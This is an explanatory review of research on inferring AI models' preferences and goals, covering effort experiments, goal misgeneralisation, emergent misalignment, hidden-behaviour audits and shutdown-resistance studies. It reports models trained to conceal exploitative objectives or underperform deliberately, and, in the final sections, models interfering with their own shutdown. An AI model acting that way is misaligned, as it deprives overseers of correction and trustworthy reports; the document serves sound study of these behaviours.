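When a model picks "ten people are saved" in a multiple-choice question, it gives up nothing, and the people are imaginary. Some researchers have therefore tested whether models will sacrifice something or make an effort for the outcomes they pick. If a model picks that option because people would live, it should also accept a loss of points to save them, or work harder at a task when good work would save them. If it picks the option for its letter, its place in the list or its familiar wording, there is no reason to expect either. Those features can't influence a task such as writing an essay, which has no options to pick from.

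Approval-seeking is harder to rule out this way. A model that seeks raters' approval will write a good essay whoever benefits, because raters like good essays. But raters may also like to see extra effort for a good cause, and then the model would work harder for the ten people without wanting them to live.

### Writing to save lives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the forced-choice method of Mazeika and colleagues on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. The models chose between outcomes from four domains: political policies, lives saved among followers of a given religion, lives saved among people of a given country, and lives saved among animals of a given species. Utilities fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the rest.

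Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt presented the task as a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model did each task twice, once for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and once for one in the bottom third. GPT-5.4 mini might write one essay to save 60 giant pandas and another on the same topic to save one cockroach. Three other language models compared the two texts in both orders without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided.

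Over half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). The win rate ranged from 47.9% for translations to 53.8% for grant summaries, and did not differ reliably from chance on any task.

Zhou and Ackerman also report that none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, but their test could have missed smaller advantages. Excluding ties, a combination had about 138 comparisons on average, and with their correction for multiple tests it would have needed a win rate of about 64% to count as reliable. The pooled result is more informative because it makes an average advantage of more than a few percentage points unlikely.

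This null result would mean little if nothing could change the quality of the texts, or if the judges couldn't detect a change. To check, Zhou and Ackerman held the outcome fixed (funding for a children's hospital) and ended half the prompts with an appeal to take the greatest possible care. Texts written after the appeal won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable advantage in 25 of the 28 combinations. They were also longer, by an average of 66 words for the failure reports, and a separate model rated the essays higher for depth of argument even after an adjustment for length. Texts written when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" won 61.2% of the time.

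Higher stakes made no clear difference. The preferred outcome's advantage didn't grow reliably with the gap in utility, and the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a prompt with no outcome at all. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't change the result either. The only hint of an effect was in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, where the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. That excess came entirely from policies. It seems to reflect worse work for disliked policies, since the models did no better work for popular policies than when the prompt had no outcome.

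The models did not work harder for the outcomes they preferred, whether those preferences were disturbing or uncontroversial. Many of the pairs compared a large number of lives with a small number, and almost everyone would share the models' ranking of those.

### Whether training has separated quality from preference

Developers train models to do good work for every user, whatever the work is for. A model might therefore care about an outcome and still write equally well when its work won't affect that outcome, much as a conscientious translator translates equally well for a charity and a casino. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) suggest in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* that such training may explain their similar results.

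One version of this objection is that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman answer it well by comparing texts written for preferred outcomes with texts written under the ordinary hospital prompt. The texts for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of the time, while texts written after an appeal for care had easily beaten those from the same ordinary prompt, so the models could have done better.

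The reply doesn't cover a model that has learned to vary its effort only when someone tells it to. An appeal for care is an instruction, and calling the model "world-class" is close to one, so the success of these prompts doesn't show that quality can respond to outcomes. Another of Zhou and Ackerman's tests, which bears on this more directly, kept the competition but made the sponsor's project something harmful, which developers had probably trained the models to avoid. After outright refusals were removed, the texts won only 40.5% of the time against texts written for no outcome.

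An outcome mentioned in the prompt can therefore lower the quality of the work. But a model trained to refuse harmful requests may write a weaker text as a partial refusal, whether or not it cares what the sponsor funds. All seven models had been trained as assistants, so the experiment can't show how their rankings would affect their work without that training. Testing models before that stage would help, although they might not have the rankings yet.

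### Advice, refusals and right answers

Slama and colleagues studied five frontier models and 72 entities, but they don't name the models or say what type of entities they used. They asked each model which of two entities had the more positive impact on the world and ranked the entities by its answers. In a separate conversation, a user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked the model which of two entities to give the money to. The ranking from this advice matched the original almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

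The match is less surprising than it looks, because the two questions are nearly the same. When the user wanted to divide $100,000, the prompt even asked the model to give more to the "more useful" entities. A model with opinions about which entities do good, but no wishes of its own, would give the same advice. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent forced choices should not count as evidence that preferences affect behaviour in other contexts. Their results support this for how hard a model tries, but its advice can still affect the world if people follow it.

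Refusals give a less direct test, since the model is not invited to express a preference by refusing. All five models refused more often when the lottery winner's choice involved entities they ranked low, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.83. These correlations could still have a common cause, because a controversial entity may get a low rating for its impact and also trigger the caution that developers train into their models.

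Slama and colleagues then tied donations to performance. The models answered yes-or-no questions about passages, and a correct answer would win a user $1,000 to give to a named entity. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to entities they ranked high, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. The strongest effect was tiny, with one model's accuracy rising from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. On harder tasks, in which the models used tools to find information or solve security puzzles, the entity made no detectable difference, but these tests had too few runs to detect a small one.

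Both studies find that a model's consistent ranking does little to predict how well it will work. They differ in how much effort can improve the work. An essay can nearly always be better, whereas a one-word answer is right or wrong, and Slama and colleagues didn't test whether asking a model to take care would raise its accuracy. But they asked thousands of questions for each of the 72 entities, so they could detect effects far too small to show up in Zhou and Ackerman's comparisons. Both sets of results are consistent with a very weak link between ranking and performance in some models.

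### Paying with coins

In both of those studies the donations were fictional. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) gave models what they actually chose. They first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about. They then built a virtual environment of four rooms, each with 20 letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks, and criticism of the model. After a tour, the model could move between the rooms and open letters, and it answered every letter it read.

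A preference counted as stable if what a model said it liked correlated with what it did. When the rooms were free, 42% of the letters Claude Opus 4 read came from the room with its favourite topics, compared with 55% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 26% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Random reading would give 25%.

In other sessions, the models had to pay to enter a room or earned coins by entering one. Entry to the favourite room cost 20 coins and entry to the room of criticism cost 2, out of a budget of 200. In the sessions with rewards, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the room of criticism paid 20. The average numbers of letters read per session were:

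| Model | Favourite topics, with costs | Criticism, with costs | Favourite topics, with rewards | Criticism, with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

In Tagliabue and Dung's experiment, a model could enter all four rooms once for 42 coins and read all 80 letters, and leftover coins could only be spent on entering rooms again. A model that understood these rules therefore gave up almost nothing by visiting its favourite room. This weakens their argument that a model must strongly prefer a room if it still takes about a quarter of its letters from there when entry costs ten times as much.

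Some models didn't understand the costs. Sonnet 4 didn't realise that paying once let it stay in a room and keep reading, and Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it had run out of coins when it had plenty. The drop in Sonnet 4's share of favourite letters, from 55% to 28%, could come from a mistake about the price as easily as from a weak preference. Rewards raise a different problem. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes by walking in and out of the room of criticism. It may have been choosing coins over letters, or treating the coins as a score that the experimenters wanted it to maximise.

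### Paying with points

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) used a simpler game. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points, and its stated goal is to maximise them. But picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as a period of shutdown, graded from 0 (none) to 10 (the longest imaginable). Five versions of the game each used a different penalty, and a sixth offered free time as a reward for picking 2.

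The game comes from a 2024 study by Keeling and colleagues, in which the penalty was pain. Some models in that study treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely". Mikaelson and colleagues hoped that concrete penalties and numbers would reduce such wording effects.

The study tested eight models in all six versions, with 50 answers at each grade. A combination of model and version counted as coherent if the model's choices changed substantially between low and high grades, the change was statistically significant, and it never reversed direction from one grade to the next. The grade had a significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations, but only 5 were coherent. In one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped taking the 3 points once the stated chance that its weights (the numbers that make up the model) would be deleted reached about 50%.

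The ban on reversals makes the criterion very strict. Suppose that a model's chance of picking 3 falls by ten percentage points at every step, from 100% to 0%. With 50 answers per grade, this orderly trade-off would fail more than half the time, because random variation would produce at least one apparent rise. GPT-4o went from always picking 3 to never picking it as the risk of deletion varied, and still didn't qualify. The count of 5 is therefore better evidence that orderly trade-offs are hard to demonstrate than that they are rare.

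In 26 combinations, Mikaelson and colleagues found no trade-off. A model that always picks 3 may be indifferent to shutdown, but it may also be following the prompt's instructions, or it may have inferred that a number typed in reply to a single message won't shut anything down. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not deliver the penalties.

They also tested whether models avoid a penalty such as shutdown for its own sake or because they expect it to lose them points in later rounds. Telling a model that this is the final round should weaken its avoidance only if later points are the reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices barely changed, which counts against the points explanation. The effect of losing capabilities on GPT-5's choices was no longer significant, which fits that explanation. However, the estimated effect shrank only from 0.20 to 0.16, and the final-round test had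 only 10 answers per grade, so the smaller sample alone may explain the loss of significance.

### Asking for beliefs as well as choices

Several of these results depend on what the model believed it stood to lose or gain. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) address this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* by eliciting beliefs and choices separately. They give a model a patient's details and ask it to diagnose a disease, rule it out, or defer. In a separate conversation, they give the same details and ask for the probability that the patient has the disease.

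Let $p$ be that probability, $c_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm and $c_{FN}$ the cost of a missed illness. Diagnosing the disease has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$, and ruling it out has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Leaving deferral aside, a model that minimises expected cost should diagnose the disease when

$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

Suppose one model thinks the disease is 30% likely and counts a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm. Its threshold is 20%, so it diagnoses the disease. Another model thinks the disease is 70% likely and counts the two errors as equally bad. Its threshold is 50%, so it makes the same diagnosis. An observer who assumed that both models believed 30% would wrongly conclude that the second one considers a missed illness more than twice as bad as a false alarm.

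Decisions about many patients reveal the threshold. Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs with a softmax formula, like the one for tokens, that makes actions with a lower expected cost more probable. The choices identify only the ratios between the costs, including the cost of deferring. They applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnosis tasks. The models' decisions were fairly consistent with the fitted costs, but all the models had trouble describing those costs accurately or adopting different ones on request.

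The method assumes that the probability a model reports is the one its decision depends on. Yamin and colleagues got similar results when they asked for the probability in other ways, so the wording of the question is unlikely to explain them, but this doesn't show that the assumption is true. They also tested the assumption by putting the correct probability into the prompt. If beliefs and costs are separate parts of the decision, the model's choices should then change as the formula predicts while the costs stay the same.

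### What a null result means

The same reasoning applies to an essay competition. Let $b$ be the model's credence that the sponsor will really pay, $\Delta w$ the amount by which extra effort raises its chance of winning, $\Delta U$ the value it places on the outcome, and $c$ the cost of the effort to the model, if it has one. A model that weighs all this should make the effort when

$$b \cdot \Delta w \cdot \Delta U > c$$

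If the model has no preference for the outcome, $\Delta U$ is zero. If it doesn't believe in the sponsor, $b$ is close to zero, and even a strong preference will have no effect. If nothing connects its preferences to its effort, the inequality doesn't describe the model, and we can't infer anything about $\Delta U$ from the quality of its essays. Zhou and Ackerman's null result fits all three explanations.

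Disbelief is probably the easiest to investigate. A researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation how likely the sponsor is to pay, as Yamin and colleagues do with diagnoses. When Zhou and Ackerman's models reasoned before writing, they rarely expressed doubt about the competition, which is some evidence that they believed it was real. The drop in quality for harmful projects is weaker evidence, because a model may avoid helping with a weapon even in a story. A better test would make the outcome real, either by donating the money or by using something the model receives during the test, as Tagliabue and Dung did with their letters.

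It seems at least as likely that the model has a preference that doesn't affect its effort, given how hard developers work to make models equally helpful to everyone. Other behaviour might still reveal the preference. For example, a researcher could offer a choice between a short task that saves one person and a long task that saves ten. Choosing the long task would mean giving something up only if the model otherwise prefers short tasks, which the researcher would have to check first.

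A null result would be good evidence that the model has no preference for the outcome only if the model believed the offer was real and the test could detect such a preference. To check the test, a researcher could first train a model to pursue an outcome, then offer that outcome as the prize for better essays. If the essays still didn't improve, the same result from an ordinary model would not be evidence about what that model wants.

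## Experiments on systems whose goals are known in advance

To check whether a test can detect a preference, a researcher needs a system whose preference they already know. With an ordinary model, nobody can check whether an inference from its behaviour is right. Some researchers therefore give a system a goal through a reward, a set of training examples or a role to play, and compare what an observer infers with the goal they chose.

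These experiments work only if the system learns the goal the researcher intended. The researcher knows what the system is rewarded for, but the system may learn to pursue something else.

### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that lead to reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading for the end of the level would have behaved identically.

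Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralisation when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue something other than its training reward.

Counting coins alone would have obscured this result by making the agent look partly successful. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. When it missed the coin, it kept moving right.

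"Reach the end of the level" is also ambiguous, since the agent might be heading for the wall or just moving right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through every time, so they concluded that it had learned to move right. It might instead have learned to get as far as possible from where it started. Starting it at the right-hand end would test that.

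The same network's internals suggested a different goal than its behaviour did. During training, a part called the critic estimates how much reward lies ahead, and the training method uses these estimates to adjust the part that picks actions. The critic's estimates were high near the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and in the passable-wall levels they peaked just before the wall. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from these estimates would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall. Process-level evidence can mislead if it comes from a part of the system that doesn't make the choice.

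Later work has mostly been about how much variety in training is needed to prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. Training that rewards one goal more than another therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent learns the difference.

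In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Whether this counts as misgeneralisation depends on whether the researchers wanted it to collect lines or yellow things, and the training reward would have been the same either way.

It also isn't obvious that such agents have goals at all. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable an agent's path is under two mixtures, one of agents that each seek some goal and one of fixed rules for acting:

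$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path, $R$ a reward function, $d$ a fixed rule, and $\eta$ the prior probability of each. In a small grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be was about $e^{16}$, or 9 million, times as probable under the goal-seekers as under the fixed rules. A path that got stuck when the starting point moved was more probable under the fixed rules. Given $\eta$, the comparison makes a fixed rule that produces the first path improbable, but can't refute it. The calculation is too hard to do for large environments.

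### The same code in answer to different requests

In CoinRun, the same training behaviour was consistent with several goals. Researchers have also shown that training language models on the same outputs can produce different models, depending on the text around those outputs.

The best-known case is an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), summarised in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small dataset) on answers containing code with security vulnerabilities. The models then wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. This broad change, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the training requests gave the insecure code an educational purpose.

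Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Inoculation Prompting*. It is easiest to follow in a simpler experiment, in which they fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on maths problems with answers in Spanish, written entirely in capital letters. The answers were the same in both versions of the training data, but each example began with an instruction to always respond in Spanish in one version and to always use capitals in the other.

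They then removed those instructions and told each model only to be concise. The model trained with the Spanish instruction answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, and the one trained with the capitals instruction answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. Each model had mostly learned the trait that its instruction did not mention.

The softmax formula suggests why. Training pushes up the logit of each token in the example answer in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives the token. If an instruction to speak Spanish raises $p$ for a Spanish word from 1% to 95%, $1-p$ falls from 0.99 to 0.05. Because the instruction already makes the Spanish word likely, training puts little pressure on the model to change how it answers in general.

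An educational request could do the same for insecure code. Tan and colleagues found that telling GPT-4.1 during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the emergent misalignment it showed after they removed the instruction. A similar-looking instruction that didn't mention flaws in the code had no such effect. But the explanation is incomplete, because models trained this way still gave some misaligned answers when told "You write secure code", which surprised Tan and colleagues.

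These experiments show that a set of training outputs doesn't determine what a model learns from them. The training context is therefore useful evidence about how the model will behave elsewhere, but it is much less informative about a single output at test time. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the models trained on educational requests wrote insecure code about as often as the models trained without that context. If, for example, one model writes insecure code for 80% of requests and the other for 78%, an insecure program is only 1.03 times as probable from the first model as from the second, so it hardly helps an evaluator tell which model wrote it.

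The experiments also do not show that two models which write the same insecure program have different aims in doing so. Both might write it out of the same habit and differ only in how they answer other questions. They do answer other questions differently, so an evaluator can tell them apart by behaviour alone, but only by asking about something other than code. The answers can also depend on the standing instructions. When these included "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", the models trained on educational requests gave misaligned answers a small fraction of the time, while the original model gave none. A test with the default instructions would not have revealed this difference.

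Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*, produced a similar effect by first training models on documents about invented characters, such as Ducky, who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After this training, the models discouraged friendships in none of 100 answers. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned them only to explain science like a rubber duck, and the models began to discourage friendships as well. Models given the same fine-tuning without the document training did not.

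Across three characters and two models, the behaviour that the fine-tuning didn't target rose from 0% to between 23% and 93%. The effect was fairly specific. In one of the models, the untargeted behaviour stayed at or below 10% after fine-tuning on similar but unrelated behaviours, such as an interest in chemistry for a character obsessed with quantum mechanics.

An evaluator would therefore have had no warning from the model's answers to the original test questions, but would have had one from its training history. Hahm and colleagues could also bring out the hidden behaviour without fine-tuning, by instructing the model to show it. It then appeared in 45% to 56% of answers, depending on the character. A behavioural test could have found it if the evaluator had thought to ask for that behaviour.

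### Inferring an assigned character

These experiments show that an observer can be misled, but not how often. Starace and Soule measured this in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* by assigning 36 profiles to Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, and training other networks to identify the profile from the model's behaviour. Each profile combined one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) with one of nine belief systems from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which range from "Lawful Good" to "Chaotic Evil".

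The model played a text adventure on a grid, where it could take or leave treasure and respond to moral dilemmas. Starace and Soule collected over 1.5 million behavioural sequences from 17,400 games and used about 1.2 million after filtering. The networks identified the motivation with 98–100% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. The best network identified the belief system with 34.0% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing.

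They also express this difference in bits. Identifying one of the four motivations takes 2.00 bits, and the networks' predictions supplied 1.95 of them, or 97%. For the belief systems, the predictions supplied 0.52 of 3.17 bits, or 16.3%.

The explanation is the same as for Bonnie and Pauline's fruit. An agent that explores and an agent that hurries to the exit behave differently almost everywhere, so nearly every game distinguishes between motivations. But a character may help a stranger out of compassion, out of duty or because the rules require it, so the same action can fit several alignments. The networks did best on Chaotic Evil (59.4%), perhaps because few other characters betray people, and worst on Lawful Neutral (23.2%).

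Starace and Soule kept only games that scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for consistency with the assigned profile. This should make the profiles easier to identify, since it removes games in which the behaviour didn't match the label. But some of the scores are odd. For example, a Chaotic Evil character who reports a warden's abuse of prisoners to higher authorities gets 0.9. Starace and Soule say such protective choices were widespread among these characters, and they suspect the model's safety training was the cause. In those cases the network had to predict a label in the prompt that may have had little to do with the choice.

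The 34% is therefore a poor estimate of how much behaviour can reveal about values. A better network might score higher, as might an evaluator who could choose the dilemmas instead of watching a fixed game. The near-perfect result for motivations is also limited, because the network only had to classify behaviour into four motivations, all of which were in its training data.

Both results got worse when other language models played the game. Accuracy for motivations fell to between 59% and 64%. For belief systems it was 16.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, 21.5% with Mistral-7B and 11.4% with Llama 3.3-70B. Starace and Soule describe all three as chance, but the Qwen and Mistral results are better than that, since random guessing would very rarely exceed 14% over the 1,080 games played for each model. A network that identifies one model's motivations almost perfectly can be wrong about another's more than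 a third of the time.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

An auditor usually doesn't get a list of candidate goals. In a blind audit by Marks and colleagues (2025), four teams of researchers investigated a model that had been trained to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to conceal this objective. Three teams identified the objective. In a later audit by Taylor and colleagues, teams that could only query the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

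Human audits are hard to repeat, because a team that knows the answer can't look for it again. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI investigator, which let them compare different kinds of access to the same models. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour on either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to stop the model from confessing, with each combination producing a separate model, for a total of 56.

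The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator always had ordinary chat access, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool:

| Access | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuations of varied plain texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus varied messages the model writes as the user | 53.2% |
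| Chat, plus replies with varied prescribed openings | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all behavioural. In each, another model wrote a varied set of prompts and the investigator saw the results. When the investigator used the same techniques without this help, it did no better than with chat alone.

Five tools that used the models' activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then given the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger training.

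An investigator with an extra tool can always ignore it, so a fall in the success rate must come from how the investigator used the tool, and doesn't show that activations contain less information than answers. The comparison measures the access, the tool and the investigator together. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these. In another case, a tool correctly picked out features related to programming competitions, but the investigator never worked out that the model was cheating on test cases.

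A correct guess also identifies a behaviour without showing what the model is choosing. One of the 14 behaviours is agreeing with users even when they are wrong. A model might do this to win approval, to avoid conflict, or because its training examples contained so much agreement. Sheshadri and colleagues would count the same guess as correct in all three cases.

### From implanted goals to ordinary ones

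The agent that moved right in CoinRun shows that a system can acquire an unintended goal without anyone implanting it. But the agent was a small network with a single source of reward, and it's hard to say how much it has in common with a language model trained on a large part of the internet and then on many kinds of feedback. Hahm and colleagues used the ordinary method of training on documents, but they wrote 1,000 documents about each character, and they leave open whether a realistic mixture of texts would have the same effect.

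Implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ordinary ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations, whereas a behaviour that emerges in ordinary training could be more diffuse. An implanted behaviour also has a short description, because someone had to write one. But the AuditBench models were specially trained not to confess. Without that training they often admitted their behaviours when asked, and an ordinary model might too. It isn't clear which of these differences matters more.

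The kind of training affects how often an audit finds a hidden behaviour. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to 33% at the higher success rate, but only to 44% at the lower one. An auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know which rate applies.

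The assumption about false alarms is also untested here. Every model had an implanted behaviour and the investigator had to make ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would report a hidden behaviour in a model that had none.

Researchers can get closer to ordinary goals by varying the training and letting the goal develop, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in 2% of levels. For language models, a researcher could train two assistants in the usual way, one on feedback where raters nearly always approve of the answer that saves more lives, and one on feedback where they often don't. An observer who didn't know which was which could then try to tell them apart by their choices. The researcher still wouldn't know exactly what either assistant had learned to choose, but would know which one had more examples from which to learn the difference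 between approval and lives saved.

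## Investigations of why an agent took a particular action

When a model does something alarming, investigators start from that single action and have to work out what the model was choosing. By then they can't choose how the model was trained, but they can often put it back in the same situation, change one detail, and see whether it acts differently.

### Models that interfered with being shut down

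The most disputed case is shutdown resistance. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in which thirteen language models worked on a simple task. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes interfered with a mechanism that would have shut them down before they finished. Some models did so in up to 97% of trials even when the instructions explicitly forbade it.

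The thirteen models differed a great deal. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that most of the results from twelve of them might well count as evidence against widespread resistance. But if even one model interferes most of the time, its developers will want to know why.

Suppose the instructions tell a model to solve some maths problems and to allow itself to be shut down, and the shutdown comes before it has finished. If the model interferes, its object of choice could be any of these:

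- its own continued existence
- a finished set of maths problems
- obedience to whichever instruction it takes to have priority, which in this case is the one about the maths

Choosing to finish a task is easy to confuse with choosing to obey instructions, because both concern the task. Clear instructions to prioritise shutdown will distinguish them, since a model that is choosing to obey will stop interfering with shutdown, while one that is choosing to finish the task will continue.

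### Saying which instruction comes first

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, investigated this behaviour in Gemini 2.5 Pro. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases, lists the behaviour they studied among ten that were alarming but turned out to have harmless explanations.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda built their own version of the test and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately took the step that would shut it down. Without any advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the instructions included a warning that a shutdown might come and a requirement to allow it, Gemini complied in 84%.

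They then read Gemini's written reasoning in the runs where it hadn't complied. Gemini consistently wrote that it needed to finish its main task, or at least save its progress. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with the advance warning, it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This suggested that Gemini was unsure which instruction to follow, so they rewrote the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over all other instructions. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs.

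The rewritten prompt also told Gemini which step to take to accept a shutdown, because some earlier runs had failed when it did nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept. Part of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from clearing up a misunderstanding about the procedure.

In a harsher version, Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the model it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. Gemini still complied every time, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each. Finally, the researchers went back to the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the maths was finished. All three models complied in every run.

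If each model chose by one consideration alone, the candidates would predict:

| Object of choice | Shutdown during the task | During the task, with shutdown given priority | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued existence | interferes | interferes | interferes |
| Finishing the task | interferes | interferes | complies |
| Obeying the instruction with priority | depends on how it reads the instructions | complies | complies |

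Only the last row fits what the three models did. However, a model could care about several of these things at once, and a clear instruction might override a weak preference for survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that their results don't rule out such a preference.

### How much 1,000 compliant runs can show

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one explanation over another. It is the probability of the result under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second. The compliance count below is Rajamanoharan and Nanda's, but the other numbers are invented for illustration.

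Suppose that a model which chooses by obedience slips up in 0.1% of runs, and that a model which also values its existence interferes in 1% of runs even when shutdown has priority. The ratio for 1,000 compliant runs out of 1,000 is

$$\frac{0.999^{1000}}{0.99^{1000}} \approx \frac{0.37}{0.000043} \approx 8{,}500$$

The result is about 8,500 times as probable if the model chooses by obedience alone as it is if the model values its existence. If such a model interfered in only 0.2% of runs, the ratio would be 2.7, so the experiment provides little evidence about very rare interference.

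The figure of 8,500 is also misleading in a more important way. All 1,000 runs used the same prompt. Someone who thinks the model values its existence needn't be sure that this would show up under such a clear instruction. Suppose they give a 20% chance that the instruction suppresses it completely, leaving only the ordinary slips. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{0.37}{0.2 \times 0.37 + 0.8 \times 0.000043} \approx 5$$

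An investigator who began with even odds would end up 83% confident in obedience. Repeating the prompt more times would not raise the likelihood ratio above 5, because the remaining doubt is about how the instruction affects the model. If an investigator was already certain that a clear instruction would suppress any wish to survive, the ratio is 1 and the result would not change their confidence in obedience.

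New situations are therefore more informative than extra runs. The shutdown after the maths is especially useful because it used the original instructions, which didn't prioritise shutdown, so a model that valued its existence had a better opportunity to show it.

### Whether a drive to finish tasks is reassuring

The original researchers replied that they had never claimed the models wanted to survive. They agree that the behaviour comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task, but they dispute how easily it goes away, since the same statement about precedence did not eliminate resistance in every model they tested. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried the original researchers' clarified prompts in their own environment and found them less effective than the wording they had written themselves.

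One of the original researchers also argued that, in such experiments, anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes a particular behaviour, and probably one that produces it. The amount of searching therefore matters, and the original team says it came across shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt.

Even if the models resist shutdown only to finish their maths, this may matter for safety. Being shut down gets in the way of almost any task, so models with very different tasks could all have a reason to prevent it. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. On this view, a model can resist shutdown without a lasting wish to survive, because it only has to work out, each time it gets a task, that being switched off would stop it from finishing.

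A researcher on the Gemini study replied that a goal the model takes from its prompt differs importantly from one it carries across situations. If the goal comes from the prompt, developers can add a rule there that shutdown always comes first. The disagreement is then mostly about whether such rules will keep working as models take on longer tasks and reason better about how to complete them.

Schlatter and colleagues found that the models they tested were consistently less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers write, than when it was in the user's message. This makes the instruction look like a less simple remedy, because the system prompt is where a developer would naturally put a permanent rule.

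### From an alarming action to a verdict

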